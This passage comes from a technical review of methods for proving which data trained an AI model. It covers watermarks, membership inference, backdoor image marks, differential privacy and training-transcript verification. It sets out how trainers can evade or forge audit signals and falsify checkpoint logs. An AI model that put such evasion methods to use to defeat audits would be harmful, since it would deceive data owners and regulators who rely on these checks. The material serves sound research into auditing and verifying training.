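| Green lists, Sander and colleagues | Fine-tuning, 7–13 billion | Next-token predictions, or generated text with a weaker signal | Model writes the text |
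| Green lists, Kirchenbauer and colleagues | Fine-tuning and pretraining, 1.7 billion | Next-token predictions | Full rewrite |
| TRACE | Fine-tuning, 3–7 billion | Generated text | Full rewrite |
| Word pairs | Fine-tuning, 2–9 billion | Generated text | A few words per passage |

Lookalike letters are invisible to readers but do the most harm to a model trained on the text. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on school mathematics problems, accuracy was 61%, 73% and 75% with the original text; 54%, 63% and 61% with lookalike letters; and 61%, 72% and 80% with TRACE.

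Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang compared the damage that marking does to MMLU, a collection of exam questions. They asked a language model to judge whether each marked question still had the same correct answer and read as well as the original. They also measured how much the accuracy of five unmodified models changed when the marked questions replaced the originals.

| | Word pairs | SynthID rewriting | Green-list rewriting | Lookalike letters |
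|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer preserved | 96% | 84% | 82% | not measured |
| Equally fluent | 93% | 88% | 86% | not measured |
| Four-word sequences kept | 35% | 14% | 7% | not measured |
| Average change in accuracy, percentage points | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 5.7 |

Part of the advantage of word pairs comes from the use of a better model. GPT-5 made the word-pair edits, while a much smaller model with 8 billion parameters did the rewriting, because watermarking requires control over each token, which GPT-5's interface doesn't offer. This requirement is a limitation of rewriting, but the comparison doesn't show how the two methods would perform with equally good models. On two sets of shorter science questions, the word-pair versions were less fluent than the rewritten ones, perhaps because a short sentence has little room for an extra word.

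Even in the best result, about one question in 25 no longer had the same correct answer, which would be unacceptable in a medical reference work. An owner can check the edits and restore the original wording wherever the meaning has changed. Restoring it weakens the signal a little but doesn't raise the false positive rate.

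## What training must do for the signal to form and last

Whether a signal forms and lasts depends largely on the trainer, who decides how to clean the data, how often the model sees it, what else the model trains on and whether to alter the model after training. These choices can be obstacles mainly for marks that a data owner plants, because a trainer who writes the signal can avoid most of them.

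### Filtering and deduplication

If a filter discards a marked document, the model never trains on it, so a negative test result is correct. But the owner can get a false negative if the trainer removes only the mark and trains on the rest of the document.

An owner should keep a mark secret until the test, because a trainer who knows the mark can remove the documents that contain it and lose little data. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on web text, after inserting book passages, biographies and test questions a known number of times. They first searched the web text for existing copies, and had to remove only 7,540 documents, less than 0.002% of the total.

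Deduplication removes repeated text, so it can delete marks even if the trainer knows nothing about them. The survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) cites work in which models trained on deduplicated data produced memorised text ten times less often. Removing duplicate documents would not affect a string shared by 200 different articles, but removing repeated passages would delete it.

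The Hubble models show how much a mark weakens. The table gives the AUC of a simple loss test on the 8-billion-parameter model, which was trained on 500 billion tokens.

| Inserted text | 1 copy | 4 copies | 16 copies | 64 copies | 256 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages from little-read books | 0.539 | 0.556 | 0.732 | 0.996 | 1.0 |
| Biographies | 0.538 | 0.652 | 0.897 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Exam questions | 0.529 | 0.628 | 0.857 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

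The team inserted these texts into a public corpus after its creators had deduplicated it, so the copies did not go through a step that many trainers apply. If deduplication reduced 64 copies to one, a nearly perfect test would become little better than guessing.

### Paraphrase

A trainer can also have a language model rewrite the data before training. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (Ertan, Böge and colleagues, 2026) tests how this affects ordinary membership inference. Its rewriting method, SAGE, keeps headings, code and citations word for word, writes three versions of each prose section, and picks the one that best combines similar meaning with different wording. It compares meanings using a sparse autoencoder, which separates a language model's internal activations into features.

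The researchers fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model for three passes on either original or rewritten text, then tested it with the originals. The main experiments used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the model's existing weights fixed. The table averages the results over five kinds of text, including research papers and Wikipedia articles. The strongest test compares the model's loss with that of a reference model.

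| | Original text | Rewritten | Rewritten, with facts and headings removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average AUC of eight tests | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| AUC of the strongest test | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| TPR of the strongest test at an FPR of 1% | 17% | 6% | 2% |
| Score on questions about the content | 49.5 | 52.8 | 49.1 |

Rewriting the text apparently did not hurt the model's performance, but the last row is weak evidence for this because training on the original text had added less than two points to the model's score of 47.8 before any fine-tuning.

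Some signal survived rewriting when the team trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, with the AUC staying between 0.7 and 0.8. Ertan and colleagues argue that a judge still couldn't rely on a fixed threshold for a single text, because rewriting shifts the scores. A claim about a whole collection is more resilient. An owner with independent, well-matched pairs of used and unused documents would need about 45 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting an AUC of 0.68, at a 5% risk of a false alarm. Detecting an AUC of 0.58 would take about 240 pairs.

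The experiment didn't include planted marks, and some kinds would probably survive rewriting better than others. Rewriting would destroy lookalike letters and most of a green-list bias, because both depend on the exact text. A random identifier in a heading might survive SAGE, which copies headings, but not the version of SAGE that removes them. Invented facts should last longest, because a faithful paraphrase has to keep them. Hubble reports some support for this from models trained on paraphrased biographies, which could still supply personal details. With many paraphrased copies, the 8-billion-parameter model supplied these details from a name alone more accurately than the model trained on exact duplicates.

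### Capacity and the size of the training set

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a model can store by training small language models on random sequences, which contain no patterns to learn. The stored information levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold about 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 520 tokens if it trains on 15 trillion tokens.

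A planted mark needs very little of the model's capacity, since a random nine-digit number contains only about 30 bits. Capacity is a tighter limit for schemes that store information about every record, such as the Song–Shokri detector and companion samples, and both worked worse in small networks.

Ordinary membership inference also depends on capacity, because a model with room to spare memorises more of its records. Morris and colleagues fitted a formula for the F1 score of a loss test, which combines precision and recall and equals 0.5 for guessing in their experiments:

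$$F_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[1 + c_1\,\sigma\big(c_2(r + c_3)\big)\Big], \qquad r \propto \frac{\text{dataset size}}{\text{capacity}}$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1, and $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ are fitted constants. Since $c_2$ is negative, the score falls towards 0.5 as the dataset grows. The published formula inverts the ratio, which would make membership easier to detect in larger datasets, but the paper's predictions match the version above.

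For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the formula predicted scores of 0.95, 0.75 and 0.55 for training sets of about 19, 77 and 171 million sequences. The measured scores were 0.96, 0.71 and 0.55. For a smaller model, the middle prediction was 0.09 too high. Morris and colleagues conclude that the loss test can't detect an average record in a model trained on 100 or more tokens per parameter, which they say describes all contemporary language models. They had removed duplicates, so the conclusion doesn't cover a mark that occurs many times.

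Whether a larger model gives a stronger signal depends on how much data it is trained on. Both sizes of Hubble model were trained on the same 500 billion tokens, and the larger one needed fewer copies of a text to memorise it. Hayes and colleagues instead increased the data in proportion to model size, at 20 tokens per parameter. They expected the AUC to stay roughly constant, but it was 0.699 for 85 million parameters, 0.547 for 489 million and 0.553 for about a billion. They suggest that small differences between training runs may explain part of this variation.

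### Exposure, dilution and timing

A mark needs more copies when the model trains on more other data. The Hubble team inserted the same texts into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, and on nearly every task the model trained on the larger corpus needed more copies to memorise them. In that corpus, 64 copies amount to about one for every 8 billion tokens. Keeping the same rate in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens would take 1,920 copies. A large model would probably need fewer, since BLOOM-176B reliably memorised file hashes after about 90 occurrences.

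Image marks also need to appear in enough of the training images. *DWBench* (Ren, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 image marks under the same conditions and found that they became unstable when few images carried a mark. When several owners marked images in the same training set, the marks performed worse or produced more false positives.

The timing of the exposures also matters. When the Hubble team inserted texts only during the first quarter of training, the final 1-billion-parameter model hadn't memorised them. Inserting them only during the last quarter led to more memorisation than spreading the copies over the whole run. Hayes and colleagues likewise found that examples used later in training tended to be easier to detect.

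Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) seem to report the opposite in *Evaluating the Dynamics of Membership Privacy in Deep Learning*. They trained image classifiers for 400 passes over the data and found that early training largely determined which hard-to-learn images would be easy to detect as training data at the end. But each pass repeated every image, so the effect of an image had no time to fade. In a single pass, an early signal has to last through all later training without that repetition.

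A data owner can't choose when the mark appears in training, although a trainer who fixes the data order can. Spreading the mark over many documents reduces the risk that it appears only early in training. If the trainer shuffles the data, a single copy has a 75% chance of missing the last quarter of training, while ten independently placed copies have only a 6% chance of all missing it.

Good training practices that trainers use for reasons unrelated to hiding anything can also weaken the signal. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that standard measures against overfitting, or starting from an already trained model, removed much of LiRA's advantage without making the model less useful. Chen and colleagues found a similar effect with an optimiser designed to improve generalisation.

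The training method must also favour learning the mark. Marks that rely on class labels fail in contrastive learning. Even among marks designed for contrastive learning, Dai and colleagues found one that was very sensitive to image resolution and another that depended on the learning algorithm. A trainer who embeds the signal can instead add a loss term, an output or a normalisation layer for it.

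### Differential privacy

The formal definition of differential privacy compares training with and without a record. Let *M* be a randomised training method, and let *D* and *D′* be datasets that differ in one record. The method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta$$

A small ε means that adding or removing one record barely changes the probability of any result. The small number δ allows for rare exceptions.

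The usual method is DP-SGD. For each record in a batch, it computes the gradient, the change to the weights that would reduce the loss on that record. It shortens any gradient longer than a fixed limit, averages the gradients, and adds random noise, which hides what any single record contributed.

To see what this does to a membership test, let *S* contain all the models that the test would flag. The inequality then compares the TPR, with the record in the data, and the FPR, without it:

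$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR} + \delta$$

Applying the definition in the other direction to the models that pass the test gives 1 − FPR ≤ $e^{\varepsilon}$(1 − TPR) + δ. Adding the two inequalities, with δ = 0, limits the membership advantage:

$$\text{TPR} - \text{FPR} \le \frac{e^{\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}$$

For ε = 1, the advantage is at most 0.46. The limit is much stricter at a low false positive rate. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, no test can have a true positive rate above 0.27%.

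The same limit applies to planted marks. Suppose a publisher puts one identifier, drawn from 1,000 candidates, in one article, and the trainer uses differential privacy with ε = 1. The identifier ranks first among the candidates with probability 0.001 if the model doesn't train on the article, and training on it can raise that probability to at most 0.0027.

The limit weakens if many records carry the same mark, because their gradients push the weights in a similar direction and add up while the noise stays the same. For *k* records, the guarantee holds with *k*ε in place of ε, and δ also grows. With δ = 0, the chance that the publisher's identifier ranks first is at most 15% for five marked articles and 40% for six. For seven, the formula gives more than 100%, so the guarantee no longer rules out reliable detection, though detection may still fail. A trainer can avoid this weakening by applying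 differential privacy to owners instead of records. Everything from one publisher then counts as a single unit, so repeating the mark doesn't loosen the limit.

Experiments with much larger ε show the same difference between individual records and shared marks. *DATABench* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) used DP-SGD with ε = 32 on CIFAR-10 classifiers. The formal guarantee at that level is too loose to rule out any practical test, but clipping and noise still stopped the test for paired copies from detecting training, even when it used all the images. Two backdoor marks that gave many images the same trigger and a changed label survived, with success rates of 100% and 84%, while three subtler marks failed.

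DP-SGD also lowered these classifiers' accuracy by 16 to 22 percentage points. Du and colleagues found that combining DP-SGD with data augmentation reduced the effectiveness of data-altering methods by at most 5.6%, while the model's performance fell by 32.86%. A trainer who wanted only to hide a mark would have options that harm the model less.

Differential privacy may reduce quality less when it is used to fine-tune a large model. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (Grigorenko, Stanojević and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter code model on private code with ε of about 30. A membership test had an AUC of 0.606 on this model, compared with 0.901 on a model trained without differential privacy, and the quality of the completions was only slightly lower. But the model with differential privacy was trained on 80,000 examples and the other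 on 8 million, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the noise.

### Robust aggregation

Unusual contributions can also disappear when several parties train a model together. In federated learning, each party, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the update to a central server, which usually averages the updates. Some servers use robust aggregation, which discards outliers to protect the model from faulty or malicious clients.

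In *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning*, Huang, Shao and Baluta (2025) simulated 30 clients, two of which trained on text with a green-list watermark. With plain averaging, the watermark passed into the shared model. Detection was strongest in a model with 410 million parameters, where the *p*-value was about $10^{-24}$, but robust aggregation raised it to 0.28. Robust aggregation increased the model's loss by at most 0.34%, so the server's operator would have little reason to avoid it.

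Marking more text didn't solve the problem. With nine marked clients out of 30, the *p*-value for a smaller model rose from $10^{-14}$ under plain averaging to 0.73 under outlier filtering. A stronger green-list bias left a clearer trace in the text but also made the updates easier to recognise as outliers. When every client used model-written text, 22% of the marked updates survived filtering with a weak bias and only 1% with a stronger one, and neither bias left a detectable signal.

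The server was trying to remove the watermark, and the researchers assumed it knew what share of clients were using one. A server that used robust aggregation only for security might remove less of the watermark, but it could still erase it by accident.

### Changes after training

Further training can overwrite a signal, though how much survives varies widely. The Song–Shokri encoding stayed readable after fine-tuning on a new task, but as few as 15% of Xu and colleagues' memorised texts remained recognisable. Du and colleagues found a similar range among dataset marks when they tried fine-tuning on clean data, repairing suspected backdoors and adding noise to the outputs. Three marking methods lost at most 11.30% of their auditing performance, while another lost up to 40.94%.

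A trainer who knows which texts to erase can try unlearning. Hubble tested three unlearning methods on inserted passages and biographies. All three made the model more like one that had never seen the texts, but also damaged its memory of similar texts it was meant to keep. Erasing a mark this way may therefore leave visible damage.

Pruning is a weaker threat, because it reduced the Song–Shokri signal only as it also reduced classification accuracy. Shao and colleagues left pruning and quantisation (storing weights with fewer digits) out of their benchmark because many earlier papers had found them ineffective against dataset marks.

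Distillation is harder for a signal to survive. The trainer makes a "student" model imitate the outputs of a "teacher" model, and the student may never see the original data. A signal tied to particular records then reaches the student only if it shows in the teacher's outputs. Of the signals described earlier, Jiang and colleagues' memorised images left no trace in the student, but radioactive image marks and green-list watermarks did leave one.

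Shao and colleagues tested something close to distillation by training an image generator on the marked dataset and a classifier only on the generated images. This hid four of their nine auditing signals, including paired copies. The simplest backdoor trigger still worked in more than 99% of cases, presumably because the generator had copied it into its images. The classifier's accuracy fell by 8 to 12 points, and the process took about 65 times as long as ordinary training.

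Distillation also makes a positive result harder to interpret. If a company trains a model on a chatbot's answers, the model may acquire a publisher's watermark even though the company never copied the publisher's articles. The test would correctly detect the watermark, but the publisher would need other evidence to show which company used the articles.

The trainer can also hide a signal without removing it, by refusing suspicious inputs or changing the model's answers. In one test by Shao and colleagues, a filter that rejected unusual images reduced the success rate of the simplest backdoor from 100% to 1.8% and lowered accuracy by less than one point. The same filter didn't hide three other backdoor marks. Since the weights are unchanged, a verifier with white-box access might still find the signal.

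### Deliberate evasion and forgery

Shao and colleagues tested nine auditing methods, 17 ways to evade them and five ways to forge a positive result. Four of the methods use traces of the training images themselves, and the other five use added features such as backdoor triggers. Six of the evasions take place before training, four during it and seven afterwards. Two of the evasions, ordinary data augmentation and regularisation, were part of every training run.

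No method withstood all the attacks. But the paper counts some attacks as successful even though they reduced the classifier's accuracy by more than 10%, which it defines as failure. One image filter, for example, hid seven of the nine signals but reduced accuracy by more than 10 points every time.

Two cheaper attacks are more worrying for owners:

- Cleaning the images with a neural network hid five signals and cost at most 3.3 points of accuracy. On larger photographs from ImageNet, it failed to hide the two backdoor marks that also survived DP-SGD.
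- Transforming each input before it reached the finished model hid eight signals, all except paired copies. For six of them, the accuracy loss was about three points or less, and the extra running time was small.

In the forgery tests, Shao and colleagues took images that the accused model had never seen and altered them slightly until the model responded as if it had trained on them. The forged images fooled nearly every method. The paired-copy test normally needed about 17% of the pairs to reach a positive result for a model that had really used the data, but it needed less than 0.3% when the images were forged with full access to the accused model. The forger chose the images after seeing the model, which the commitments and public draws described earlier would prevent.

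Two methods would have flagged the innocent model even without a forgery. Dataset inference gave a *p*-value of 0.01, and a basic membership test gave a score of 0.54, just over its threshold of 0.5. A backdoor test that examines the model's behaviour near its decision boundaries resisted forgery best. With full access, only one of the five forgeries succeeded against it.

### Why a missing signal is weak evidence

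An owner who draws a mark at random can calculate the false positive rate without knowing anything about the training run, but the true positive rate depends on choices that only the trainer knows. A positive result can therefore be strong evidence that the data was used, even when a negative result is weak evidence that the trainer left it out.

Suppose a judge initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the trainer used the data, and the test has an FPR of 1%. If the TPR is 40%, a positive result raises that probability to 98%, but a negative result lowers it only to 38%. With a TPR of 99%, a negative result would lower it to 1%. The owner usually can't tell whether the TPR is high or low, and the trainer may have lowered it deliberately.

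If the trainer admits to using another marked collection from the same owner, the verifier can test for that mark first as a positive control. Finding it would make the absence of the disputed mark more informative, provided that both collections had similar marks, the same number of copies and the same treatment during training. If the verifier can't find the known mark either, the absence of the disputed mark is very weak evidence that the disputed collection wasn't used.

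The table shows the training conditions each kind of signal requires and what could prevent its detection even when the trainer used the data.

| Kind of signal | What training has to provide | What can prevent detection |
|---|---|---|
| Song–Shokri detector | Joint training with the detector and enough capacity | Labelling the data "nonmember"; replacing the output layer, for black-box reading |
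| Companion samples | A companion for each record and, in the best version, separate normalisation layers | Leaving out the companions; any change to the record's file before testing |
| Ordinary membership inference | Repeated exposure or a small dataset relative to the model | Regularisation, paraphrase, dilution, differential privacy |
| Random strings and copyright traps | Many copies of the exact text, some of them late in training | Deduplication, filtering, paraphrase |
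| Invented facts | Many documents that keep the fact | Removing factual details, dilution |
| Green lists and word pairs | Marked wording in a large share of fine-tuning data, or many passes in pretraining | Paraphrase, dilution; robust aggregation, for green lists |
| Radioactive images and paired copies | Fine image detail, usually in at least 1% of the training set | Regenerated images; differential privacy, for paired copies |
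| Backdoor image marks | The trigger and, for many designs, the original labels | Image cleaning, transformed inputs, output filtering |

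## Proving the training data when the trainer cooperates

A cooperating trainer can offer a verifier much more than an outsider could obtain. It can train on data that someone else has marked, hand over its records, and save copies of the weights during training. But a trainer may cooperate only because a contract, regulator or treaty requires it to, and still have something to hide, so the verifier needs checks that a dishonest trainer would fail.

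### A data trust with hidden signatures

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes a public data trust that would collect web text and images and license them to commercial AI developers for a share of their revenue. Developers who joined would promise to train only on the trust's data.

The trust would hide digital signatures in the data to check that a developer had used it at all. Each signature pairs an input $x_i$ with a secret key $y_i$. In a text dataset, the trust would put $y_i$ directly after each occurrence of $x_i$, replacing whatever was there. A model trained on this text should complete $x_i$ with $y_i$. The trust would query the finished model and count how many keys it returned.

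Chan and colleagues list four requirements for such a method:

- Finding the signatures in the data is computationally difficult.
- A model that makes even one pass over the data returns each key with high probability.
- A model that never trained on the data returns each key with only low probability.
- The signatures don't significantly reduce the model's performance.

They say it is unclear whether any method meets all four requirements, and they offer their own designs only as ideas to test. Later work suggests that the second requirement is much harder to meet than the third. The trust can meet the third by drawing each key at random, as in the rank test. The second is harder because a single exposure leaves little trace, as the OLMo and Hubble experiments showed. Repeating a signature would make it easier to learn but also easier to find, which conflicts with the first requirement.

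Even with perfect signatures, a developer could train on its own private data as well as the trust's, and the model would still return every key. Chan and colleagues suggest checking whether the model performs better than scaling laws predict for the amount of data the developer requested. Scaling laws relate a model's performance to its size, data and computing power, but they are too imprecise to reveal a modest amount of extra data.

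Their main answer is Proof-of-Learning, which Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021 to settle who had trained a model. The developer submits a training log of the kind Kong and colleagues forged, and the trust repeats some of the training to check the log.

### What a training transcript has to show

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) builds on this method. It defines a Proof-of-Training-Data as any protocol that lets a trainer convince a verifier of which data produced a model. The trainer hands over a training transcript containing the data, the code and settings, and a series of checkpoints (saved copies of the weights), the last of which is the finished model.

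A valid protocol must, with high probability, accept an honest transcript and reject any false transcript that a trainer could feasibly compute. Proof-of-Learning only has to stop cheats who use less computing power than the original training run, since a model thief gains nothing by using more. But a company with illegal training data might well use more to hide it.

A trainer can falsify a transcript in two ways. It can make up checkpoints that don't result from training on the declared data, or it can produce checkpoints by really training on a substitute dataset built to lead to the same final weights. As an example of the second, a trainer could declare the finished weights to be the "random" starting point and then train on harmless data without changing them much.

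The verifier could repeat the whole training run, but a government that did this routinely would need as much computing power as all the developers it audited. Choi and colleagues instead provide tests that need less computation, which they describe as heuristics rather than a provably correct protocol. Such tests will almost certainly miss a transcript that is wrong about only a few records.

### Repeating part of the training

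The most reliable test is segment retraining. A segment is the stretch of training between two checkpoints. The verifier starts from checkpoint $W_{i-1}$, trains on the data that the transcript lists for segment *i*, and compares the resulting weights $\hat{W}_i$ with the reported ones, $W_i$. The error is

$$e_i = \frac{\|\hat{W}_i - W_i\|}{\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\|\hat{W}_i - W_{i-1}\| + \|W_i - W_{i-1}\|\big)}$$

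The denominator is the average distance the weights moved in the two versions of the segment. The verifier has to set a tolerance, because even an honest segment won't give an error of exactly zero.

Retraining takes a lot of compute, and random spot checks reliably find only widespread fraud. Suppose a transcript has 18 segments and the verifier retrains five at random, using more than a quarter of the compute of the original training run. This will catch at least one false segment 98.5% of the time if nine are false, but only 28% of the time if one is. The verifier needs a test that uses less compute, so that it can check every segment and identify the ones worth retraining.

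### Memorisation between checkpoints

Choi and colleagues found such a test in a temporary form of overfitting. A model fits the data it has just seen unusually well, and this advantage fades as training continues. For a record *d* and weights *W*, they define the memorisation score as

$$M(d,W) = \overline{L}_{\text{held-out}}(W) - L(d,W)$$

where $L(d,W)$ is the loss on the record and $\overline{L}_{\text{held-out}}(W)$ is the average loss on records kept out of training. A high score means that the model predicts the record better than typical unseen data. Some records are easy to predict anyway, so the more useful quantity is the jump in the score from one checkpoint to the next:

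$$\Delta(d,i) = M(d,W_i) - M(d,W_{i-1})$$

Suppose the average held-out loss falls from 3.20 to 3.15 during a segment, and the loss on one of the segment's documents falls from 3.30 to 3.17. The document's score rises by 0.08, from −0.10 to −0.02. The document is still harder to predict than average, but the model improved on it more than on held-out text.

The verifier can also use the jumps to estimate how much of the declared data the trainer skipped. The verifier picks a small fraction *p*, such as 10%, and finds the value below which the lowest 10% of held-out jumps fall. Records that the model really trained on should rarely fall below this value, while skipped records should behave like held-out ones and fall below it about 10% of the time. If *q* is the share of the segment's records below the value, and the trainer skipped a share κ of the segment, then

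$$q \ge \kappa p, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \kappa \le \frac{q}{p}$$

If 3% of the segment's records fall below the value, the trainer skipped at most about 30% of the segment's records. (The published definition reverses an inequality and would select the highest jumps, but the surrounding text and the results match the version here.) A large *q*/*p* marks the segment for retraining but doesn't prove that the trainer skipped anything.

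### Tying the data order to the data

None of these tests detects a substitute dataset if the trainer really trained on it. To build one, a trainer needs to steer the weights towards a target. It can do this by choosing convenient starting weights, arranging ordinary records in a particular order, or creating records that push the weights that way.

Choi and colleagues prevent this by removing the trainer's control over the starting weights and data order. Both must come from a seed that depends on the whole dataset:

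$$s = H\big(H(d_1)\,\|\,H(d_2)\,\|\cdots\|\,H(d_n)\,\|\,r\big)$$

Here *H* is a cryptographic hash function, ‖ joins strings together, and *r* is a 32-bit number the trainer picks so that it can run several experiments on the same data. Public random number generators turn *s* into the starting weights and the order of the records. The last records in this order become the held-out set, so the trainer can't pick an unusually easy or difficult set for comparison.

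Changing a single character in one record changes the seed, which changes the starting weights and the order of the training data. A trainer therefore can't design a record for a particular moment in training, because adding it would reorder the others. According to Choi and colleagues, this also rules out the forged logs of Kong and colleagues, which depend on choosing substitute batches. But the defence only works if the trainer followed the rule from the start, so it can't authenticate the logs of models trained in the usual way.

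The verifier still has to check that the trainer used the required order. It samples records from each segment and counts how many have a jump above the median for the whole training set. If the reported order were unrelated to the real one, each record would have a 50% chance of being above the median, so the verifier can calculate a *p*-value as for the paired articles.

The defence is weakest for the starting weights. Choi and colleagues argue informally that training a large network can end at a huge number of different sets of weights, so a random start is very unlikely to lead to a chosen one. They acknowledge that this argument fails for simple linear models, which reach nearly the same solution from any start.

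### Tests on GPT-2 and Pythia

For their main experiments, Choi and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text, slightly less than one full pass through the dataset. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which divided the training run into 18 segments. They also tested published checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, whose developers have released the exact order of the training data.

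On average, memorisation of a segment's data was highest at the checkpoint immediately after the model trained on it. A sample of 1% of the data was usually enough to see this, and sometimes 0.1% was. The effect was clearer in larger models and weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low. By the end of the 70-million-parameter run, the jumps in memorisation for trained and held-out records overlapped closely, but the pattern remained clear in the 1-billion-parameter model.

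The researchers then simulated four kinds of false transcript.

| Deception | Simulation | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Joining two training runs | Switch to a different run after the ninth checkpoint | A sudden large change in the weights, and no memory of earlier segments |
| Inventing checkpoints | Straight-line steps from the fifth checkpoint to the final weights | No peak in memorisation after each segment |
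| Skipping declared data | 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment left out | A higher estimate of the share skipped |
| Adding undeclared data | 50% more web text, or 5% more data in the form of computer code, in one segment | An unusually large change in the weights, confirmed by retraining |

A trainer could try to disguise the invented checkpoints by briefly training each one on the data it supposedly saw. This would restore the peaks in memorisation but would also move the weights further, which might expose the forgery. Estimates of skipped data worked well for GPT-2 and the two larger Pythia models but were too loose to be useful for the smallest Pythia model.

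The tests add about 1.3% to the compute used for training. They require four sets of losses, each on 1% of the data, and computing losses takes about a third as much compute as training on the same records. The 1.3% excludes segment retraining. In the GPT-2 run, each retrained segment would add 5.6%, so a verifier who retrained two would use about 12% of the original training compute.

The tests also require the verifier to have access to the trainer's data, weights and code, as well as hardware that can repeat the trainer's calculations closely enough. The seed requires the data to exist before training, or at least to arrive in large batches. This excludes reinforcement learning, in which the model generates much of its own training data as it goes.

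### A planted signal and a fading one

The data trust's signatures and the jumps between checkpoints both show that a model trained on particular data, but they suit different situations. Someone has to plant a signature before training, and it must survive until the model is finished. The verifier can then read it by querying that model, without checkpoints. Most planted signals work this way, whether the owner hides them in the data or the trainer writes them with a detector, as Song and Shokri do.

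The memorisation that Choi and colleagues measure appears for ordinary records, so nobody has to plant it. It doesn't have to last, but the verifier must measure it at a checkpoint from soon after the model saw the data. A publisher with access only to the finished model is usually too late to detect it.

A random key can support a claim about a single document, because it gives a calculable false positive rate even if it appears in only one article. Jumps in memorisation vary so much between records that the test based on them relies on averages over many records. The memorisation test is therefore good at showing that a transcript broadly matches the training run, but not that one particular article was in it.

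A trainer can also plant a signal at each checkpoint. In *PoLO* (2025), the trainer divides training into stages and watermarks the model at the end of each, deriving each watermark from the previous watermark. The verifier checks the chain of watermarks and the model's accuracy without repeating any training. This avoids attacks on segment retraining, but the verifier no longer gets any evidence about the data, because the chain links the stages to each other and not to the documents used in them.

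### Proving that nothing else was used

A publisher may want to know whether its articles were used, while a regulator may want to know that a company used nothing beyond an approved list. Membership signals are much better suited to the publisher's question, because the verifier needs a record or mark to test, and nobody can test for every document that a trainer might have concealed.

Choi and colleagues encountered this problem when they added undeclared data. The memorisation tests didn't detect the addition, because the model had still trained on all the declared records. Retraining exposed the extra data, but the verifier had to know which segment to retrain. The change in the weights helped identify that segment, although a trainer could hide the change by skipping some declared data at the same time. The researchers conclude that their method can't yet detect copyright violations,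 because it misses small additions.

To prove that it used no other data, a trainer has to account for all of the training, from the random starting weights to the finished model. Even then, the verifier has to check the list of data for the disputed material. *PoT* (Sun and Zhang, 2023) shows how to make this check without revealing the list. The trainer hashes each record and combines the hashes, level by level, in a Merkle tree, until a single hash, the root, represents the whole dataset. After publishing the root, the trainer can prove that a given record is or isn't in the tree by revealing only a few hashes.

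On the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, verifying that 1,000 images were absent took 0.053 seconds with the SHA-256 hash function, and verifying that 1,000 were present took 17 seconds. Every answer was correct. Sun and Zhang compare this with an accuracy of at most 63.7% for membership inference, but membership inference relies on evidence in the model, while the tree shows what is on the trainer's list. Their design also includes a cryptographic proof that the model trained on the list, but the experiments tested only the tree.

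As with companion samples, an exact hash misses altered copies. A trainer could remove one comma from an article and then prove that the original isn't on the list. A regulator concerned about the content would have to search the list for similar text as well as exact matches.

### Recording every update

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, record every update to the weights instead of saving occasional checkpoints. For each update, a program running alongside the training code adds an entry to a signed chain. The entry contains hashes of the data and a short numerical summary of the weights before and after the update. Each entry depends on the previous one, so the trainer can't later change an entry without breaking the chain.

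The program produces the summary by multiplying each weight matrix by a fixed, much narrower matrix. The summary after one update must match the summary before the next, which makes it hard to swap in other weights between updates. Liu and Sharma prove that any change that leaves the summary intact must affect many weights at once. They also tried to alter the behaviour of a 100-million-parameter model without changing its summary, but couldn't make a meaningful change undetected.

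The program also repeats a random sample of updates to check that they used the declared data. In the experiments it repeated 1% of them. If each false update fails when the program repeats it, the chance of catching at least one of *k* false updates is

$$1 - 0.99^k$$

The chance of catching at least one false update is 63% if there are 100 of them and 95% if there are 300. If a trainer slipped a single undeclared article into one update, the chance of catching it would be only 1%. Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection at the amounts of added data that earlier work found sufficient to poison a model. Choi and colleagues' memorisation tests did poorly at detecting the same additions. The chain can be searched exactly for any declared record, so the uncertainty is whether the chain is complete.

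For a model with 2 billion parameters on two GPUs, recording and checking increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. This overhead is small enough for many developers, but the practical version runs the checking program on the trainer's own machines. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't forge the program's behaviour or extract its code, which they deliberately obscured. This is a strong assumption, since a company with a lot to hide would have good reason to try.

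### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof replaces this assumption with cryptography. The trainer publishes a commitment to the data and weights, then proves that a specified calculation on the committed values gives the claimed result. The verifier can check the proof quickly and learns nothing else about the values.

For training, the calculation would be every update from the starting weights to the finished model. A complete proof would therefore rule out undeclared data in that run, however little there was. Such a proof is hard to produce because it has to cover every intermediate value in the calculation, in a kind of exact arithmetic that AI chips handle poorly. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that the prover allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total for one step of fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model.

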